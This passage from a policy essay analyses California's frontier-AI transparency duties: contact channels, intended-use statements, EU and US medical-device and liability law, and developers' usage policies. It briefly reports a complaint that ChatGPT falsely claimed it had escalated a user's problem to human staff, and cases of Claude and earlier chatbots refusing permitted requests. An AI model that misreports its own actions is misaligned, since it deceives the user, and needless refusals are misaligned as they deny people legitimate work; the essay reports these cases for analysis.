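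The court held that "direct" means without an intermediary, rejecting the federation's argument that only a phone call qualifies. "Effective" means that people can get adequate information within a time that fits their needs or legitimate expectations. The insurer needed a second channel besides email, but a web form was enough because the insurer answered questions within 30 to 60 minutes. It also had to offer a non-electronic channel to anyone who lost internet access partway through an exchange and asked for one.

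The court ruled similarly in a 2019 case against Amazon, C-649/17, under a different consumer directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *An e-commerce platform such as Amazon is not obliged in all cases* (2019), explains that requiring every trader to offer a phone line would be disproportionate. Traders may use contact forms, instant messaging or callbacks as long as consumers can reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. Information about the channel must be clear, but a phone number that appears only after several clicks isn't automatically too hard to find. National courts decide whether a particular channel is good enough.

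In both cases the court judged a channel by what happens when someone uses it, which is a better test than whether an address exists. This test also lets the standard vary with the problem. Someone who has found a sexual image of herself that a stranger made with the model needs a faster response than someone asking whether the model supports Welsh, who can wait a week.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about automation. Article 12 requires each provider of intermediary services, which carry or store other people's content, to have a single point of contact for its users. Users must be able to choose how they communicate, and the provider may not rely solely on automated tools. Article 11 requires a separate contact point for authorities. The Act clearly covers social networks, but it is less clear how far it covers a stand-alone chatbot that writes its own answers.

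India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require online intermediaries to publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer, who must acknowledge complaints within 24 hours. An amendment in February 2026 cut the deadline for resolving most complaints from 15 days to seven. People who are unhappy with the result can appeal to a government-appointed committee. A company that breaks the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

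These are strong incentives to close complaints, but not necessarily to resolve them well. A grievance officer can answer within a week and still have no influence over how the company trains its models. The appeal committees also give the government a say in disputes about what people may post, which is a lot to give up for faster replies. California could adopt the deadline without the committees.

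### Five hard cases

A developer might list its press office, as xAI did in the model card for Grok 4.20. A natural person can write to a press office, but whether this counts should depend on what the office does with messages from people who aren't journalists. If it forwards them to the right team, the developer has a decent argument that it complies, but if it discards them, the developer has enabled only journalists to communicate with it.

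A contact form behind a login is harder to judge. If accounts are free and open to all, anyone can technically reach the form. But opening an account usually means accepting the developer's terms, which a person with a grievance may not want to do, and some people can't log in at all. FedScoop (2025), a news site about US government technology, published complaints about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. One person wrote that they were paying $20 a month for ChatGPT but could not log in to cancel because the company's website did not recognise their account. A login-only contact form would not help this person. A developer could solve the problem by also publishing an email address.

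A chatbot is hardly a way to reach the developer if no employee ever sees the conversation, although a developer that offers no other channel could argue that it communicates through the chatbot it built. A chatbot that reliably passes messages to staff could more plausibly count, but users may not be able to tell whether their messages get through. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* includes an FTC complaint from a ChatGPT subscriber in Pennsylvania who had lost hours of writing. According to the complaint, ChatGPT repeatedly said that it had escalated the problem to human support and was contacting support staff every hour, when it had contacted nobody. The subscriber was using the ordinary product, not a support tool, but a support chatbot built on a similar model could make the same false claims.

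In LG München I's *Irreführende E-Mail-Angabe im Impressum* (2025), a regional court in Munich ruled against an internet-security company over the only email address in its legal notice. Anyone who wrote to the address got an automatic message saying that the company no longer accepted support requests there. The company argued that email was out of date and pointed to its phone numbers and support portal. But German law specifically requires an email address, and the court held that the address has to be usable. MTH Partner's *Internet law actual communication must be possible via the email address provided* describes an earlier dispute over a Google support address that also sent only automatic replies.

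The Munich court's reasons are also relevant to California. Email lets people describe a problem in their own words and attach evidence, while a form may force them to choose a category that doesn't fit. The court also thought a dead address was an added obstacle, since it falsely suggests that people can use it to reach the company. It did not object to standard replies as such, and noted that companies have discretion over how they answer.

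"Enables" should rule out an unread mailbox in California too, but a violation would be harder to prove than in the Munich case, where the company announced in writing that it wasn't accepting requests. If a mailbox sends no reply, an outsider can't tell whether anyone reads the messages.

The last case is a channel that only customers can use. In March 2025, a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. She had not raised this with OpenAI because she could not find a contact number, according to the complaint, which Gizmodo published. She had paid OpenAI nothing and was not the person using the chatbot. California's phrase "natural person" covers her, so a channel only for account holders shouldn't count. India's rules cover her more explicitly by giving "a user or a victim" the right to complain.

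The EU's e-commerce directive is less clear about people like her, since it protects "recipients of the service". Still, when a German association against unfair competition welcomed the Munich ruling, it said that email remains fundamental for third parties who want to alert a company to legal violations, according to heise's *Regional court ruling*.

### Whether people find the channel

The argument for requiring a contact channel has four premises: affected people can find the channel, their messages reach someone able to act, the developer acts, and outsiders can see when it doesn't. The last matters because a developer has less reason to stop ignoring people if no one else notices. If any premise is false, the channel will do much less good.

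Even specialists have trouble finding the right channel. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke to did not know about existing reporting routes, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Partly as a result, people post many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on social media.

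Longpre and colleagues do not say how many researchers were unaware. They also built their own reporting tool, which gives them some reason to stress the problems with existing ones. But they consulted staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among other experts, so their criticism draws partly on views from inside the companies.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found no way to report a security flaw to 96 (36%) of the 264 AI companies they took from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. They checked each company's website, the main bug-bounty platforms (which let companies pay people who find flaws) and search engines. The share is probably much smaller among the companies that California regulates, because most of the 264 are not frontier developers, and the companies with the clearest policies on AI flaws were typically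 the ones that provide models.

Piao and colleagues also searched for security.txt files, which are small text files that websites keep in a standard location to give a contact for security reports. Surveys in the early 2020s found these files on a fair number of the most popular websites and on very few others. These surveys measure whether a contact exists, which is little evidence of whether anyone answers.

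Unlike California's law, the standard requires each file to include an expiry date, so a reader can tell when a contact may be out of date. A contact in a transparency report can stop working a month after publication with no indication on the page.

A legal duty to publish a contact should help most by making the contact easier to find. Journalists, researchers and consumer groups will know where to look, and they can pass the address on. It will help ordinary users less, because few of them will think to open a system card when a chatbot gives their child dangerous advice.

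### Whether the message reaches someone able to act

The best evidence on whether reports reach their recipients comes from experiments outside AI, in which researchers warned website and network owners about security flaws. In a 2016 experiment, researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications. They used generic email addresses, domain registry contacts, and intermediaries such as hosting companies and national computer-emergency teams. They compared the results with a group of sites they did not notify. Only 2,064 of the reports (5.8%) reached their recipients. When an owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%.

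Multiplying the two rates suggests roughly one fix for every 40 reports. The notified sites did only slightly better than the others, and about three-quarters of the applications were still vulnerable after a month.

The 5.8% is not a good estimate for frontier developers, because the researchers had to guess at addresses or rely on registry entries, whereas a frontier developer chooses its own address and has a legal reason to keep it working. If anything, the experiment supports California's requirement, because the biggest loss came from bad contact details, which a published contact should fix. Finding reliable contact information is still a challenge for security researchers, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025).

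In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks, varying whom they wrote to and how much they explained. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's registered contact worked better than any others, including those sent through national emergency teams. This fits the European court's view that direct contact means contact without an intermediary.

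A message can reach an AI company and still go to the wrong team. The disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied were mostly written for conventional security, and only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI risks in them. Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data, were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaking and 17% for hallucination, where a model makes things up.

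Yet when the same researchers examined 320 publicly recorded incidents involving AI companies, most concerned content safety. The problems the public experiences are therefore often ones that security teams decline to handle. Security teams have good reasons to decline them. They can't patch a model's tendency to invent facts the way they would patch a server, and thousands of reports about wrong answers would bury the few about stolen data. But developers then need another way to receive those reports, and a general contact channel is the obvious choice.

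Reporting forms can also fail to collect what the recipient needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model version was involved, how the person accessed it and where they were, but most forms ask only for the model's name. But asking for everything would put people off. The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields, and a worried parent is unlikely to complete the longer ones.

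### Whether the developer acts

Some FTC complaints published by FedScoop describe trouble getting help or a response from OpenAI. A paying subscriber in Taiwan wrote that instructions from ChatGPT had wiped their storage drives and that customer service provided no human support. Another person claimed that OpenAI had blocked or ignored messages to its legal address and bug-report channels. The same person claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to pay them $500,000 a year, so this account needs particular caution.

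Other people got an answer, though not always a good one. One customer who asked for help with a $600 business subscription wrote that a support agent instead refunded the money and deleted the workspace, along with a year of saved work. Another described a human specialist who suggested a workaround without mentioning that it would cost extra. When a third accused ChatGPT of manipulating its users, OpenAI replied that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

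FedScoop could not verify the complaints, and OpenAI declined to comment. The complaints also can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI fails to respond, since people who get a helpful reply seldom write to the FTC. Gizmodo counted 93 complaints about ChatGPT over roughly a year, when the product had about 700 million weekly users. Many were about problems other than reaching OpenAI, such as fake ChatGPT websites. Still, the complaints show that some people turned to the FTC after failing to reach the company or get a useful answer from it, which is enough to make the contact entry worth having.

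The experiments with website owners support the same conclusion. Even among owners who read a warning, more than half left the flaw in place. In the study by Li and colleagues, most recipients took no action, those who did often fixed only part of the problem, and repeated messages did not help. The warnings were specific, technical and accurate, and the flaws had known fixes. Complaints about AI models are usually vaguer, and the remedy may require retraining, so developers could well act on a smaller share of them. However, a frontier developer has far more staff and a more valuable reputation than a typical website owner.

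Evidence from AI is limited. Piao and colleagues recount a case in which researchers reported that hidden characters in a text could fool several commercial language models. They got little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time. That was before chatbots were widely used. The largest companies have since built proper reporting programmes, but they still promise the general public little. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI asks people who encounter safety issues to "please reach out" and says it takes every report seriously, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

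A message can have some value even if the developer does nothing, because it creates a dated record that someone told the company about a problem. That record makes it harder for the company to say later that it didn't know. The LG München I judges similarly described email as a way for customers to assert their rights and trigger legal effects. For this purpose, a channel that gives the sender a copy is much better than a chat window that disappears.

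### Whether outsiders can see a failure

The researchers who wrote to website owners could measure failure by scanning the sites again for the flaw. This is harder with an AI model. A person who reports a dangerous answer can repeat the question, but the model may respond differently each time, so a better answer might be due to a fix or to chance.

Longpre and colleagues found few signs that companies publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with rivals whose models may have the same flaw. Of the 12 systems they compared, nine allowed some form of public disclosure, but only three let people report anonymously. Without anonymity, a contractor who fears losing work might reasonably decide not to report a flaw.

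Their own tool instead lets a person fill in one form, with six required fields, and send the report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Someone other than the developer then has a copy and can ask what happened to it. This is a sensible way to show when developers don't respond, but the tool is new and its designers have not yet measured whether it gets more reports answered.

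Governments can also require companies to publish information about how they handle complaints. India requires social media companies with more than five million registered users to publish monthly figures on the complaints they receive and the action they take. China's published response times serve a similar purpose for individual users. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, but it won't cover ordinary messages to developers.

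The Attorney General's staff could test every published channel by writing to it from private email addresses, as customers, researchers and people who have never used the model, and recording who replies and how long it takes. No public study appears to have done this for frontier developers, so outsiders don't know how often the companies reply.

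## What a statement of intended uses says and does

An intended-use statement reports the developer's purpose for a model, which may differ from what the model can do and from what people end up doing with it. Suppose a developer has built a model partly for hospital paperwork. The developer could write any of the following sentences about the model, but only the first is an intended-use statement.

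| Kind of statement | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "We built this model to help clinicians draft discharge letters." | Evidence of other purposes, such as a sales plan |
| Description of capabilities | "The model answers 92% of nursing-exam questions correctly." | A repeat of the test |
| Marketing claim | "Hospitals save hours every week." | Figures from the hospitals |
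| Use restriction | "Customers must not let the model discharge patients." | Nothing, because it is a rule that customers can only obey or break |
| Forecast of actual use | "About a tenth of conversations will concern health." | Usage data |

The categories are hard to tell apart in practice. "Not intended for diagnosis" could mean that the developer forbids diagnosis, that it never tested the model for it, or that it wants to avoid liability for it. The sentence binds a user only if the developer also includes it in terms the user has accepted. As Chae and colleagues argue, a model card can convey information, but it can't set rules or divide responsibility between a developer and the people who build on its model.

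### Ruling something out

A statement of intended uses is informative only if it rules something out, and "writing, coding, research and other everyday tasks" rules out almost nothing. Readers can test a statement by thinking of several plausible uses, such as marking school essays, and asking whether it makes any of them less likely to be what the developer intended.

If a developer built its model for almost everything, a short list of intended uses would be false, but the developer can say so and still rule things out. It can limit the users (trained clinicians, adults) or the conditions (English only, with a person checking each answer). It can also say where it has and hasn't tested the model. This last option is probably the most useful to a downstream developer, who can act on "tested on notes about adult patients, not on notes about children" without guessing at anyone's intentions.

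Few developers of downloadable models seem to go that far. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of popular model cards often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures behind them.

### Who relies on the statement

Customers read an intended-use statement to decide whether a model suits their task. Lawyers read it after an accident to argue about who took the risk. Regulators in some fields read it to decide which rules apply.

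These readers give the developer conflicting reasons for what to write. To inform customers, the developer should be specific and admit the model's weak spots. To limit its share of the blame, it should exclude as many uses as possible, including ones it knows are common. Where the law attaches duties to a purpose, the developer can also save a lot of money by leaving that purpose out. A hospital that reads "not for medical use" therefore can't tell whether the developer excluded medicine because the model is bad at it or to reduce its own legal risk.

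SB 53's duties don't depend on a model's purpose, so a developer can't escape them by describing its model differently. Purpose matters far more under the EU's AI Act and US medical-device law.

### Intended purpose in the EU

Apart from its bans, the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or prioritise emergency patients. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Because sales materials count, a provider can't safely describe one purpose to customers and another to regulators.

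This definition covers finished systems, not the models inside them. It is easy to apply to a program that only sorts CVs, but harder to apply to a chatbot that can sort CVs and do many other things. For such systems, paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) suggests that authorities will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider's documents present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where the system is capable of such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

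Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. For example, if a company's usage policy bans using its chatbot for hiring decisions but its website shows a recruiter ranking applicants with it, the chatbot is high-risk under the draft. The company would have to either accept the duties for high-risk systems, or remove the demonstration and state the exclusion clearly in all its materials.

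The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as creating a presumption that broadly marketed AI systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The draft is less effective against a provider that excludes every high-risk use in the same words in every document, but knows that customers ignore the exclusion. Its system appears to stay outside the high-risk category. The excluded uses then count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) treats as outside the intended purpose. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for such misuse, but that duty doesn't apply to this provider because its system isn't classed as high-risk.

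The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

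### Intended use in US medical-device law

US regulators have dealt with this kind of disclaimer for much longer. A product is a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers who want to avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore have a reason to deny that intention.

The FDA infers a product's intended uses from outward evidence. Section 801.4 of its regulations (*Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR) equates intended uses with the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, a sales representative's spoken remarks or the product's design can show that intent, as can the fact that a company knowingly offers the product for a purpose that appears in neither its labelling nor its advertising.

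The FDA strengthened this rule in 2021. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the agency had previously said a maker's own expressions determine its intent. In the new text, the FDA says only that these expressions may show intent, so it can find a medical purpose even if the maker makes no medical claims.

Under one proviso, a company does not take on a new intended use solely because it knows that health professionals use its device for that purpose. The proviso covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted, so it does not protect the maker of a chatbot that has never been through that process and whose users are patients.

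As written, the US test is broader than the EU's, because the AI Act's definition covers only what the provider has written and said. The Commission's draft reduces the difference by including what the system can do. California's legislature chose neither test for the "intended uses" in a transparency report. A court could accept the developer's list or, following the device rule, compare it with the developer's advertising, which would make the list much harder to fake.

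The device rules do not fit generative AI well. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the technology, which the agency describes in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as one of the technology's risks, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices.

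### A hospital builds a triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to build a tool for its emergency department. The tool reads nurses' notes and patients' vital signs, scores each patient's urgency and orders the queue. The model's system card says it is "not intended for autonomous medical decisions".

The hospital has departed from the card if the software reorders the queue by itself, but not if a nurse sees each score with the reasons for it and then decides. If the nurse has only ten seconds per patient and approves nearly every score, lawyers could argue either side, because the card does not define "autonomous". The hospital would be wise to ask the developer about the design before building the tool, and to keep the answer.

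In the EU, the hospital would be the provider because it built an AI system and put it into service under its own name. The tool would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the draft's chapter on listed uses, cites systems that prioritise emergency-department patients without making a clinical assessment.

Having a nurse approve the scores would not change this. The same chapter classifies a tool that flags life-threatening calls in a queue as high-risk, even though a human call-taker makes the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) makes the general point that human oversight can't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Act requires that oversight of high-risk systems.

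If the tool also assesses patients clinically, it is probably a medical device. Osborne Clarke thinks both routes into the high-risk category would then apply. The draft's wording suggests otherwise, since it applies the triage entry only where the device route is unavailable. The difference matters mainly for timing, because the device route starts eight months later.

The developer must still document its model, but it does not become responsible for the triage tool. Much the same would apply if the hospital had adapted a finished chatbot, because Article 25 of the Act transfers the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but Article 25(2) lifts that obligation if the provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.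 An exclusion can therefore leave the hospital without the documents it needs to make the tool safe. The sentence in this card is probably too narrow to have that effect, since a tool can be high-risk without being autonomous.

In the United States, the FDA would examine the hospital's finished tool, not the model. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that one of them is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and need not rely primarily on the software. The version with a score and reasons has a fair chance of meeting this criterion, the ten-second version has a smaller chance, and the fully automatic version has none.

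Software for time-critical decisions may also fall outside the exemption. The FDA's January 2026 guidance dropped most of its earlier language saying so, but according to the National Law Review, the old position remains in at least one place. It is also unclear how willing the FDA would be to act against a hospital over a tool for its own patients.

The developer's position in the US depends more on its conduct than on its model card. If its engineers helped the hospital build the automatic version, the FDA could use their work as evidence that the developer intended that use. The agency has also floated a scheme in which developers voluntarily file information about their models, including model cards, for device makers to cite. Filing would not authorise a model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the device maker would still have to prove its product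 safe and effective.

### A health feature sold to consumers

A real example is Health in ChatGPT, which CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes as a dedicated space for sharing medical records. When OpenAI announced a feature called ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the feature was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and suggested using it to understand recent test results and prepare for appointments.

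The notice rules something out, so it is better than an empty list of uses. But it is hard for a user to apply, because explaining a test result can amount to a diagnosis. For example, HbA1c is a blood test for average sugar levels, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. A user who asks what the test measures wants an explanation, but if they upload a result of 6.9% and ask whether they have diabetes, an assistant that explains the result well has more or less diagnosed them.

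The objective test is useful here because it lets the FDA consider the product's design. If the product normally answers yes to the second question, its behaviour is evidence of a diagnostic purpose, regardless of the notice. If it explains the threshold, says that doctors usually repeat the test and urges the user to see a doctor, the design supports the notice. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law-firm bulletin on JD Supra, similarly warns that functionality, as well as labelling and claims, can bring low-risk health software under the FDA's oversight.

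OpenAI could not rely on the exemption for software that advises clinicians, because its users are patients. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA confirms that its device policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. OpenAI could better argue that general health information falls outside that definition, or that the feature's risk is low enough for the FDA to choose not to regulate it.

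Business groups want the FDA to keep that boundary firm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce insists in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that "device" should not include software functions outside the statutory definition. That is correct as law, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular chatbot meets that definition.

The notice has not been tested much so far. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are spreading while no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Judging by its design, a feature that interprets a person's own test results looks fairly close to a medical device, and a notice alone should not settle whether it is one.

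### Less harm or less blame

The argument that these statements reduce harm rests on the developer knowing more about its model than a buyer does. If the developer says where it doesn't trust the model, a careful buyer can choose another tool, add a human check or run tests. This works only if the developer knows the weak spots and admits them, and the person choosing sees the statement and has a realistic alternative. These conditions hold reasonably well for a hospital's purchasing department, but not for someone with chest pain at two in the morning and no health insurance.

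The objection is that a developer gains legal protection from an exclusion even if nobody changes their behaviour. Adding another exclusion takes almost no effort, so the list will tend to grow until it covers every use likely to end in a lawsuit, including profitable ones. The responsibility then falls on people who know less about the model. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups have made a related argument to the FDA. They want technology companies held responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

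Developers can reasonably reply that the hospital chose the task, knows its patients and can test the tool on its own records, while the developer may not know the tool exists. Healthcare providers also have an interest in the outcome, since any liability they avoid falls on someone else.

But a hospital can't test for a change it doesn't know about, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that companies building on outside models may not be able to see how the developer trained, evaluated and updated them. The FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect such updates, including through contracts.

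It is probably fairest to hold the developer responsible for general faults and unannounced changes, and the hospital responsible for its choice of task and its staffing. An intended-use statement supports this division when the developer supplies test results with it, but an exclusion without test results gives the hospital more responsibility and no more knowledge.

A developer's conduct is also evidence of whether it means an exclusion. A company that trains its model to decline a task, or turns away customers who want the model for that task, probably means what it wrote, because doing so costs money and annoys people. If a company excludes medical diagnosis in its terms but advertises to worried patients, it probably doesn't mean the exclusion.

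### Foreseeable misuse

Product liability law is the main check on a disclaimer, because a maker's liability depends on how people could be expected to use a product, not just on how the maker wanted them to use it. US courts disagreed about this principle in cases about car crashes. In 1966, a federal appeals court rejected a claim about a car that had protected its driver poorly in a side-on crash, reasoning that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to design for crashes because they are predictable, even though cars are not made for crashing. Most US courts followed *Larsen*.

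California applies the same idea to products generally. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when the product is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Many US courts also prefer a safer design to a warning if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger. For a health chatbot, that might mean building it to recognise the signs of a heart attack and tell the user to call an ambulance, rather than relying only on a notice under the text box.

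The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

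A disclaimer can even help the injured person's case. A developer that writes "not for diagnosis" has shown that it expected people to try, so it will struggle to call the misuse unforeseeable. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so it could hardly argue that it didn't foresee a question about symptoms. Someone who goes to some length to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards has a much weaker case.

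If the tool in the hospital example puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue, the patient can sue the hospital for negligence. Under the EU directive, the patient could also claim against the developer if the model was a defective component that made the whole tool defective. In the US, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. A developer whose engineers helped design the automatic queue would therefore be much more exposed to liability than one that only sold access to its model.

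Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still argue that the hospital misused the model, and the hospital can still argue that the model was faulty.

Product liability is an incomplete check. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, go forward. The injured person must usually still prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm, which is difficult when a model gives different answers to the same question. Product liability also mostly covers injury and damaged property, not purely financial loss. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's tax advice would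 have to rely mainly on contract and consumer law, where a clear disclaimer is often a better defence than it is in product liability.

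## Restrictions and conditions on use

A restriction forbids a use of a model. A condition allows a use only if the user does something else, such as having a professional check the output. Developers published both long before California required it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Some developers used their policies to keep out competitors or particular industries, and few explained how they enforced those policies. Klyman worried that this variety would fragment the market, since a company that switches models has to check a different set of rules.

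### Where developers put their rules

A developer's usage policy rarely contains all of its restrictions. Anthropic lists at least five documents that can limit what a customer does: its consumer terms, commercial terms, usage policy, supported regions policy and service-specific terms. Terms of service usually set a minimum age and rules for using the output. A list of supported countries excludes people everywhere else, even if their intended use is harmless.

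Developers of downloadable models put their rules in a licence. Meta's licences for its Llama models incorporate a usage policy and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The Llama 4 licence also does not grant companies based in the European Union rights to the models that handle images.

Access programmes are the strictest form of restriction because the developer chooses the users. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI has used a milder version since 2025, requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its models through its API.

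California's disclosure requirement covers restrictions and conditions wherever they appear, so a transparency report that summarises the usage policy but leaves out a ban on users in certain countries arguably omits a general restriction.

Some of these rules mainly protect the developer. The most common is a ban on using a model's output to train a rival model, which all four developers in the table below impose. A long list of restrictions is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful about safety.

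### Four policies compared

Developers revise their policies often, so the table gives the date of each version. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (October 2025) | Google (December 2024) | SpaceXAI (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Universal bans, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain products | One list of banned purposes | One list of banned purposes | A short list of principles with examples |
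| Important decisions about people | Qualified human review and disclosure that AI is involved | No automation in sensitive areas without human review | No automation that harms individual rights without human supervision | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| Published room for exceptions | Some government contracts | National security work, with OpenAI's approval | Educational, scientific, artistic and similar uses | Official testers may get around safeguards |
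| Training rival models on outputs | Needs permission | Banned in the terms of use | Banned in the terms for developers | Banned in the terms of service |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans no industry outright, a change from the industry bans in Klyman's survey. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Anthropic requires human review in areas including law, medicine, finance, insurance, housing and employment. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) list 13 sensitive areas, including migration and law enforcement.

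The policies' similar-looking rules on human review could treat the same product differently. For the hospital triage tool in the previous section, OpenAI's wording forbids the version that reorders the queue by itself and allows the version in which a nurse reviews each score. Anthropic said in an earlier *Usage policy update* that its requirements for high-risk uses applied to consumer-facing products. Under that wording, neither version of the tool would need a human reviewer, because its users are hospital staff, not patients.

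Google's exceptions make its rules harder to apply. Its policy allows an otherwise prohibited use if the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm, and Google decides when it does. A researcher studying extremist propaganda may well qualify but can't be sure in advance.

### Rules and refusals

A written restriction is a promise the user makes, whereas a model usually refuses a request because its developer trained it to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes the model's behavior, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Only the usage policy is a restriction in California's sense.

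A developer can prohibit a use that its model does not refuse. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, came with a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the ban technically and could not see what the Department of Defense typed into the model. Many ordinary rules also have no matching refusal. For example, a model can't determine whether a landlord who asks it to rank tenants will have a person review the ranking, or whether a student will hand in the essay it writes.

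Models also sometimes refuse requests that usage policies allow. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic wanted to obstruct the agency's work, and the company worked with its partners to fix the problem. Some earlier chatbots declined to explain how to "kill" a computer process, although usage policies did not forbid it.

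California requires the developer to publish its usage policy but not what the model refuses to answer, so readers of a transparency report can't use the list of restrictions to predict refusals. A company that wants to build a tool for toxicologists needs to know both, because the policy may permit the work while the model refuses half the questions.

### What counts as "generally applicable"

California's phrase probably covers rules for a class of users as well as rules for everyone, because both apply to anyone who fits the description, without individual negotiation. On this reading, the rule "customers who give legal advice must have a lawyer check it" is general even though most customers don't give legal advice.

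Leaving out individually negotiated terms can hide important information. If a developer bans surveillance in its public policy but lets one police force do it under a private contract, the report can truthfully list the ban, and the public would have no way of knowing about the exception. The Act's wording does not plainly require the developer to mention the contract, or even to say that it grants exceptions.

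A model built for a few customers is harder to classify. Suppose a developer makes a version for intelligence agencies and gives all of them the same terms. Those terms seem generally applicable because they bind every user of that version, although almost nobody outside government can use it. If the version also counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model, there is a fair argument that the developer must publish the terms. The developer could respond that its contract with an agency requires secrecy, since the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

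### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The most important dispute over use restrictions so far concerned terms of this kind. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) first used Claude in 2024. In July 2025, it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

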